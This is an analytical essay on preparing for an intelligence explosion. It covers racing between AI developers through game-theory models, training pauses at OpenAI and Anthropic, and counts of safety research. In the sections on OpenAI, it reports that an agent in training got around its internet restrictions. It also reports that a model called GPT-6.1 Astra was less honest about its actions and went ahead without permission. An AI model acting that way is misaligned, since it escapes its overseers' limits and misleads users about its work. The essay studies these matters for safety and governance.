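Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Merging all frontier AI projects into one would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give a few people a great deal of power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a similar conflict between controlling AI and distributing it. He guesses that if the transition goes badly, the cause will be a combination of smaller failures.

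### The case for leaving it to later AI

Much of this preparation could be wasted effort. Someone might spend two years designing property law for asteroids, only for a better AI to do the job in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, there is little point in searching for drug candidates by hand if AI is about to make the search much faster.

*Which questions can't we punt?*, another Forethought essay, develops the objection. At some point AI will make humanity's capacity for strategic research 100 times greater than it is today. The essay's rough guess is five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Research today on a question that matters only after that point could be orders of magnitude less valuable. People should therefore assume that questions about the later stages can wait, unless they have a particular reason to think otherwise.

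The objection also has a moral version. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that most people don't care about AI welfare, wild animal suffering and similar topics, so extra time might not help. An aligned superintelligence might handle these problems better than people would, even if nobody had directed it to. A compromise would be to build human-level AI, use its help, and delay superintelligence until the philosophical questions are better understood.

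Waiting for better AI works only if AI becomes good at the relevant kind of thinking before the decision is due, and if the people deciding have access to it and are willing to take advice they dislike. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* expects philosophy and strategy to keep lagging behind other AI skills, partly because it is hard to produce correct answers for training. Access is also a problem. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models.

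A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* calculated how much the prospect of AI help reduces the value of working on a question now. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do over 100 times as much work on the question as people can do now, work on it today loses about half its expected value. If the chance is 90%, it loses about nine-tenths. If returns to research are logarithmic, so that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the work already done, people should give the question half as much effort in the 50% case as they give an equally important one that AI won't help with, and a tenth as much in the 90% case.

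The prospect of better AI is a reason to do less now, but rarely to do nothing. One of the essay's writers replied that, for some questions, the chance of later help can exceed 90%. For example, people before the Industrial Revolution might reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

Whether a decision can wait for better AI depends on more than how competent the AI will be. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* distinguishes questions that AI can answer well from questions that humans ought to answer themselves.

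### Where the reply holds and where it is weak

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some challenges arrive before AI can solve them, and that some solutions are available only for a limited time.

The argument against waiting for better AI is strongest for AI takeover, because nobody can leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. People may be able to leave much of the work to weaker systems, but they have to make those systems trustworthy first.

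The case for acting early is also strong for power grabs by people. These could come before an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. If such a grab succeeded, we couldn't rely on a later superintelligence to restore the balance, since the same people would control it. *Which questions can't we punt?* also says that near-term coups may need attention, but that there is little case for working directly on coups that would require much stronger AI.

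Defences against biological weapons can't wait, because people will still have to manufacture and distribute those defences, however well AI designs them. Barak argues that open-source models will eventually make it impossible to block dangerous information, so restrictions on models only delay access to it. Governments could use the delay to improve virus detection, protective equipment, vaccine production and the screening of DNA orders.

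Agreements to share power are the best example of a solution that won't stay available, because a country that has already won the race to superintelligence has no incentive to make one. The United States and China could agree now that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of an enormous amount of wealth may be worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it.

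A country that wins the race would have no incentive to keep an early agreement unless something still bound it afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that credible commitments are very hard to make, and hope that AI can help, perhaps through automated systems that enforce treaties. But such systems might arrive only after it has become clear who is winning, and a country that puts its chances of winning at 95% has much less to gain from insuring against a loss than one that puts them at 50%. The urgent task is therefore to develop ways of checking and enforcing an agreement, because a promise alone would probably fail.

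Limits on power within a country look more promising. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. Courts and legislatures already exist to enforce such limits. Agreement will be harder once particular people can see that they stand to gain.

Some decisions about digital minds can probably wait for better AI, such as exactly how a company should respond when a model reports distress. General norms may be harder to change later, especially because companies have a financial incentive to train models to deny that they have interests. It makes sense to adopt cheap, provisional protections now and leave most of the details open.

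The case for acting before better AI arrives is weakest for the settlement of other star systems, which probably can't begin until late in an intelligence explosion. The best argument for acting now is that early rules set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years. But in its later list of projects, Forethought was much less confident that space governance matters now than it was about its other ideas.

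Rules about space launches could matter long before anyone needs to divide up the galaxies. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also considered whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space.

All these preparations also deserve less weight the more likely AI takeover is, since most of them matter only if people stay in charge. Someone who thinks takeover is 90% likely should give them about a tenth as much weight as someone who thinks it is almost impossible.

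### Choosing what to prepare

Nobody in 1925 could have listed the main problems of the following century. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour measures that would improve decisions across many challenges, including unforeseen ones. They suggest building AI tools that check arguments, make forecasts and advise policymakers. Forethought thinks that getting AI capable of strategic reasoning even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal. Governments can also train officials to use AI and remove rules that needlessly keep them from using the best models.

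Another proposal is to agree in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing 50% of machine learning researchers' work. That would make a gradual change harder to overlook. There may be little time left to choose a threshold, since Anthropic's August figure, on a slightly different measure, was already about 25%.

AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. They have a lot of influence now because they are hard to replace, but they will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs.

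MacAskill and Moorhouse also want developers to decide how AI should behave when its instructions conflict, such as when a president orders it to do something that could violate the Constitution. They hope power grabs will be harder to carry out if AI refuses to help with them.

Barak thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent power grabs will fail. An AI system in a classified setting may know too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab, and governments will press for models that refuse less. Barak would also not want AI to have the autonomy to leak secrets, even for a good cause. It would be better to give powerful AI to the press, the public and the bodies that oversee government. The two approaches are compatible, but oversight lets people correct a mistaken refusal or a missed warning.

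Some of the preparations would slow the explosion. The leading country and its allies could build a large enough lead to act cautiously when progress is fastest, or governments could require safety tests before release. A stranger suggestion is to speed up algorithmic progress now, so that less room remains for a sudden jump later. This looks unwise at present, because it would sacrifice preparation time for an uncertain reduction in the peak speed.

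To choose among preparations, people can ask when the problem will arrive, when the option to act will expire, and how long the preparation will take. The first two answers set a deadline, and the third determines how far ahead of it work has to begin. If that starting date comes before useful AI help is likely, people should begin now. For example, if a country needs a treaty by 2031 and negotiations take four years, it has to start in 2027, even if excellent AI advice will be available in 2028.

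| Preparation | Problem arrives early? | Option expires? | Takes years? | What to do now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defences against engineered viruses | Quite possibly | No | Yes | Start building |
| A union of AI researchers | Yes | Yes, when AI can replace them | Perhaps | Start organising |
| AI for oversight bodies | Yes | Possibly, if power becomes concentrated | Often | Start with access and training |
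| A US–China deal to share power | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Start with enforcement |
| Rights for digital minds | Unclear | Partly, if bad norms take hold | Probably | Adopt cheap, provisional protections |
| Rules for settling other star systems | No | Only if early treaties set precedents | Yes | Keep the option open |
| Defences against advanced nanotechnology | Probably not | No clear sign | Unclear | Train a few experts |

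Some preparations can also take too long to be useful. In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that transformative AI is likely a decade away, which would leave time to negotiate treaties and reform institutions. If it arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project has projected, a four-year negotiation that starts now will finish too late. Governments should still start negotiating in case Ord is right, but they also need measures they can complete within months, such as giving oversight bodies access to the best models.

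## Why does a company or country rarely slow down alone?

A developer that slows down alone bears the disadvantages of waiting, while everyone shares the benefit of its caution. A less careful rival may also overtake it, in which case the delay has done little to improve safety. So even a company that thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may keep going. The strength of this pressure depends on how much a developer expects to gain by racing while its rival waits, and on whether it believes the rival would wait.

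### A game for two developers

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, influence and its own safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

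Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets 10 points by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Racing is 2 points better in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both developers are careful and well informed. Reassuring A that B will slow down doesn't help, because A would still do better by racing.

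Now suppose that racing could cause an accident that harms the racer too, so a lone racer's payoff falls from 10 to 6:

| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| A races | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B slows down, A now does better by slowing too (8 against 6). If B races, A still does better by racing (4 against 2). The outcome where both slow down and the outcome where both race are therefore stable, because neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

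A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B slowing down. On average, slowing is worth 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p, to A, and racing is worth 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p. Slowing is better only if p is above one half. If p is 40%, A expects 4.4 from slowing and 4.8 from racing, so it races, although it would much prefer that both slowed down.

The more dangerous racing looks to the racer, the less sure A has to be that B will wait before A is willing to wait too. A would need to be more than two-thirds sure if a lone racer could expect a payoff of 7, but only more than one-third sure if a lone racer could expect 4. However, an accident at B could also hurt A. If that risk reduced A's payoff from waiting alone from 2 to 0, the threshold in the second game would rise from one half to two-thirds.

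### Why knowledge and verification matter

A and B can both consider racing dangerous and still race, because neither is sure that the other sees the danger. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B shares its view of the risk. If B doesn't share it, B is still playing the first game and will race. If B does share it, A thinks B would slow down only 80% of the time, because B has doubts about A. A therefore puts the chance that B slows down at 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and races.

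Public statements such as "Pacing the Frontier" may help a little, since each company's leaders can see that their counterparts have signed. But signing is easy, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a delay that hurt its business.

Verification, which lets parties that distrust each other check that an agreement is being kept, is more useful. In the second game it can raise A's confidence above the threshold. In the first game it can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose A races secretly until B finds out and starts racing too. A gets 10 until then and 4 afterwards. If B takes a fraction f of the period to respond, A averages 4 + 6f. This is less than the 8 A would get by cooperating as long as f is below two-thirds, so B doesn't have to catch A immediately.

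This depends on B being able to catch up once it knows. If an intelligence explosion turned a few weeks' head start into a permanent advantage, inspectors would have to be much faster.

Each side also has to be able to prove its own good behaviour. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that chip smuggling could ruin a deal that both the United States and China wanted. If the Chinese government couldn't account for smuggled chips because it didn't know where they were, American negotiators would suspect a secret project.

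### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes the number of competitors and what they know about each other's progress, both of which the two-player game leaves out.

In one model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, the teams are so close that one can greatly improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

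A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. The payoff from winning is s × e higher than from losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also brings an expected loss of ε/n, from the added risk when the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

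If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams take bigger risks to compensate for their lower capability.

If all teams have full information, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, and that is not worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, so a narrower lead makes the AI more dangerous.

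With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them generally make disaster more likely. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

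Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't be very cautious without risking its lead. The risk when teams know everyone's capability can be higher or lower than when each knows only its own. With two teams and µ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know no capabilities, 67% when they know everyone's, and 78% when each knows only its own.

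This is consistent with the two-player game, in which knowledge helps, because the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In the two-player game, A learns whether B will hold back, while in the Armstrong model the teams learn who is ahead. An ideal inspection would confirm that a company was keeping to an agreement without revealing how close it was to its next breakthrough. That may be hard in practice, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capability can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

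The percentages are only illustrations. In the model, there is one race with one winner, every team knows exactly how risky its choices are, and there are no agreements or regulators. Real developers release a series of AI models and often misjudge the risks. They also can't easily remain ignorant of each other's progress, because they can test each other's released models. I would be surprised if it were best in practice for companies to know nothing about each other, but the link between a narrow lead and weak precautions is plausible.

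### How much of a lead would a leader give up?

At maximum enmity, the leader in the full-information case spends its whole lead on safety, but no more, because the second team would then find it worthwhile to overtake. People in the field seem to expect a leader to give up less. Kokotajlo once took a show of hands among about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from frontier companies. The typical answer was that the leader would be about three months ahead and would give up a third of that, or about one month, for safety.

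Such a poll is mild evidence that people close to the industry expect little slack, but it is not evidence of how much a company would really give up. The people in the room were not a random sample, most did not work at a frontier company, and everyone could see how their neighbours voted. They were also guessing about a decision that few of them would make.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo calls a leader's plan to slow down alone "burn the lead" and expects it to gain a few months at most. That would be far less time than he thinks alignment needs, which is probably more than a year.

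Kokotajlo's team has also run about 100 war games, in which people play company leaders, governments and the AIs themselves. Most begin a few months before AI research is automated, and the players usually race. In one game, the players acting as AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. Governments sometimes agreed to an emergency shutdown, but usually too late. Role-play is a poor guide to what real executives would do, especially when the organisers choose the starting point, but these games show that people can persuade themselves to race even when the warning is explicit.

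### When a country moves first

A government can make all its companies slow down together, which removes the race between them but not the race with other countries. In September 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He gave the American lead over China as his reason.

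Kokotajlo thinks a country would lose less by moving first than this suggests. Chinese developers copy many American ideas, so slower American progress would slow them too. Kokotajlo also expects China to take negotiations more seriously if the United States has already accepted limits that set back its own companies. In the second game, accepting such limits would raise the rival's estimate of p, because a determined racer would not accept them. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if China also thinks that racing is dangerous or that it will lose the race.

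### What OpenAI did

OpenAI has slowed down alone more than once. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones and gathered evidence about the model's behaviour. The company writes that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

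OpenAI gives two reasons for its August pause, the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while such a model is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused partly to keep a promise it had made before it knew what keeping it would involve. Its leaders can still approve or reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the policy, under the supervision of a board committee.

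In September OpenAI paused again, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks. Condon says the company expects it will have to pause again as new problems emerge.

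On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), although *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) presents the decision as the latest step in the company's effort to slow down.

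There was a trade-off behind this. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that a model should stay within its permissions without giving up as soon as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed the training pause and the decision to hold the model back, and said the company's safety requirements slow its releases.

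The shelved release is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI still had a new product to sell, since the model's predecessor was less than a month old, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. Withholding an unreliable product also protects a company's reputation.

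The training pauses are better evidence, because they delayed research that customers never see. They fit the second game fairly well, because the break-in gave OpenAI good reason to believe that racing could harm OpenAI itself. But it paused to repair particular weaknesses, and it has not said how much the delays cost. A company would find it much harder to slow down for many months with no specific fault to fix and a rival close behind.

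### What Anthropic did

Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale reports a delayed training run but treats pacing as a task for the whole industry. On Zvi's reading, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators on its own, but the rest of pacing has to apply to everyone. The prospectus also describes automating AI research as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

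Anthropic's finances help explain that position. Zvi puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, much of which it must pay whether or not it uses the compute. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Zvi considers disappointing and links partly to a period when rivals' models compared well with Anthropic's. However, Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A delay of a month or two would probably not endanger the company, but Anthropic could lose customers and its place at the front.

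In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier unilateral commitments to pause. In the second game, that is the right choice for a developer that thinks the chance of its rivals slowing down is below one half. A promise to slow down if others do can still be valuable, as long as the others believe it and make the same promise.

OpenAI takes a similar view of larger slowdowns and says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. When Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards, OpenAI replied that it was open to policies covering the entire industry, not just one company. Each company's position is understandable, but if they all wait for a common rule, they will keep racing until there is one.

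Competition law may also make it harder for companies to slow down together, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, release no new top model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Because of the legal concerns, Zvi asked Anthropic to do this without announcing or promising it. That might avoid the legal problem, but it would also make it harder to convince rivals that Anthropic was slowing down.

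### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that a "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract talented staff, which encourages rivals to adopt those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

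Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

In the first game, this would add a reward for slowing down. If recruits and customers made that reward larger than 2 points, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A reward that large is quite plausible for practices that cost little, and Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits that pattern. It is less plausible for a delay of several months, which could cost a company far more than it gained in goodwill. OpenAI's most expensive restraint followed its own accidents and test results rather than an example set by Anthropic.

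The main criticism is that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and by doing so it speeds up everyone else. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, though it still works to some extent for others, and that being ahead accelerates the field. But he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes.

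The Armstrong model partly supports the critics, since another strong competitor usually adds to the risk. But all the teams in the model follow the same strategy, so the model can't represent the competitor Amodei has in mind, one that is more careful than the others and changes how they behave.

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the commitments the company dropped in February. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

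Anthropic's business plan depends on automating AI research, so the accusation of inconsistency is hard to dismiss. Whether Anthropic has made the world less safe is a separate question, which depends on what its rivals would have done without it. If they would have advanced almost as quickly and taken fewer precautions, Anthropic's influence may well have been worth the extra speed. But if its success pushed them to automate research sooner, their copying a few of its safety practices is unlikely to make up for that.

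## What share of published AI research is about safety?

About 8% of the papers that leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026 were about AI safety, up from 0.3% in 2019. These figures are good evidence that researchers in general pay more attention to safety than they used to, but they are a poor guide to what frontier developers do, because most published research comes from universities and the developers do not publish most of their capability research.

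### A count of 55,794 papers

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Three of the most important, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accept 20–30% of submissions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* draws on a collection of every paper these conferences had accepted since 2019.

The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. The team published the model's instructions and its reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check the result.

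| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Papers on other subjects | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

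The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so the 2026 share is roughly comparable with those of earlier years. But the number of papers will rise once the team adds NeurIPS.

Between 2019 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers grew by 735 and the yearly number of papers on other subjects grew by 8,813, or about 12 for every additional safety paper. The other papers include work on fairness and reliability, so not all of them advance capability.

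The 25-fold rise in the share depends on a starting count of only nine papers in 2019. If the model had missed another nine that year, the rise would be half as large. The increase from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is much more reliable.

Mislabelling of ordinary papers as safety could explain the trend only if the model's error rate had risen enormously. Even if all nine papers it labelled as safety in 2019 were mistakes, the error rate that year was only 0.3%. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers labelled as safety in 2026 would be wrong. The error rate may have risen since 2019, because more papers now study language models and fall near the boundary of safety research.

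Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, got nearly the same result from 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Safety made up 0.5% of papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. The two studies are not fully independent, since both used DeepSeek models and the three conferences above supplied 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers. However, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family relabel samples of the papers. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 85% of the time on whether that subject was one of its main aims. A human reader agreed with the original labels in 96 of 131 disagreements.

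### What the safety papers study

Four topics make up 73% of the safety papers at the three conferences:

- Interpretability accounts for 657 papers.
- Alignment training accounts for 457.
- Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a model fail, accounts for 298.
- Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 286.

Some topics that matter a great deal for an intelligence explosion are almost absent. In eight years the conferences accepted nine papers on control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned), five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them), three on biological risk and two on AI welfare. They accepted more on scheming and deception, with 34 papers, and on tests for dangerous capabilities, with 55.

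Silva and Oduro found that control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together make up 1.3% of safety papers. The same four topics make up 4.3% in the count of 55,794 papers, which includes 2026. Both figures are low, but Silva and Oduro go too far in concluding that the catastrophic risks used to argue publicly for safety research barely appear in the field's peer-reviewed work. Many people study interpretability and alignment training to prevent those catastrophes.

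A topic may also have few papers because people publish the work elsewhere. The team that counted the 55,794 papers warns that much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. Convenience probably matters too. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, suggest that researchers favour problems that already have data and tests. For example, anyone with access to a model can try to make it produce harmful answers, while a realistic test of control takes much more work to build.

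### Who writes and funds them

Most of the growth in safety papers came from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. The team searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed links for about 600. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of links to organisations, which is too few to change the conclusion.

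This could mean that safety has become a normal part of machine learning, or that more ordinary work on language models now counts as safety. The data don't show which explanation is right, because the team did not score papers for relevance to extreme risks. It found that language models judge this relevance badly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The order depends partly on the team's rules, because a fellowship could count as the leading organisation even if it was only thanked in the paper, while a company counted only if its own staff led the work. When the team counted every paper with at least one author from a company, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

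Open Philanthropy supports far more of this work than any other philanthropic funder. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Most safety papers list none of the three.

### How the definition changes the answer

Both counts use a narrow definition of safety, centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. Broader definitions give higher shares and slower growth.

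Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for safety keywords, which also cover discrimination, hate speech and false information. They counted about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, while papers on generative AI rose from about 900 to 9,000. Even under this broad definition, only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none studied the loss of skills through reliance on AI.

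The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI counts papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. It finds that the category's share of papers at four general conferences has stayed at about 8% since 2019. Within the category, security and safety papers grew by 23% in 2025, to 641.

| Count | What it includes | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
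| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier safety | 0.7% (2020) | 6.1% |
| Silva and Oduro | Frontier safety | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Also discrimination, harmful content and false information | 9% (2022) | 12% |
| Stanford HAI | Also privacy, fairness and transparency | About 8% (2019) | About 8% |

The flat Stanford figure is hard to reconcile with the others. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety and ethics papers together rose from about 5% of the total in 2020 to 12% in 2025. Keyword lists may miss work that uses newer terms, but the counts also cover different conferences.

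A paper can also belong to two subjects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) classified 6,442 papers by their keywords and found that 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9% both. A model that can assign only one class to each paper will leave some of the mixed papers out of its safety count. Silva and Oduro's definition puts most work on social bias under ethics, which partly explains why none of their 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its title or abstract. But only 11% of those papers mention any harm to people or social groups, so the definition is probably not the whole explanation.

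Older counts that went beyond the leading conferences produced much lower shares. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a very broad definition of safety, yet put it at only about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023. The total for all AI research includes a lot of applied work, such as medical AI.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

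*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) compared the safety share of research published by three frontier developers. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index since 2023. Finke gave only the titles to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded to one. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's output to see how the safety share changed over time.

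The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation for safety mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The evidence is too weak to support that ranking. OpenAI's 59 posts amount to about six a year, and the confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly do. Finke also acknowledges that a front-page blog post is very different from an entry in an index of papers. Anthropic's share might have fallen only because its product teams had begun to publish more.

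A reader commenting on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program did not search. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety posts and 10 others, a safety share of 67%. If half the safety posts are on a site the program does not search, the measured share is 50%. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work to the separate site over time, the measured share would fall even if the true share stayed the same. Finke accepted the criticism and said a second version would be needed.

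Another reader argued that the question can't be answered from public data, because the companies rarely publish research that makes frontier models more capable. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and publishes 15 of them, and runs 80 capability projects and publishes 8. Safety is 20% of its projects but 65% of its publications. The same reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look low compared with the other companies'.

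This secrecy probably distorts older comparisons too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of papers from five large American companies and 12% of those from six American universities. The companies may have cared more about safety, or they may have withheld more of their other work, which would raise their safety share without any extra safety research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that organisations published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

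Safety research can also stay private, because some results are commercially useful and a company may not want rivals to have them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collected 80 papers from the same three developers and warned that its collection left out unpublished work.

### Chinese developers

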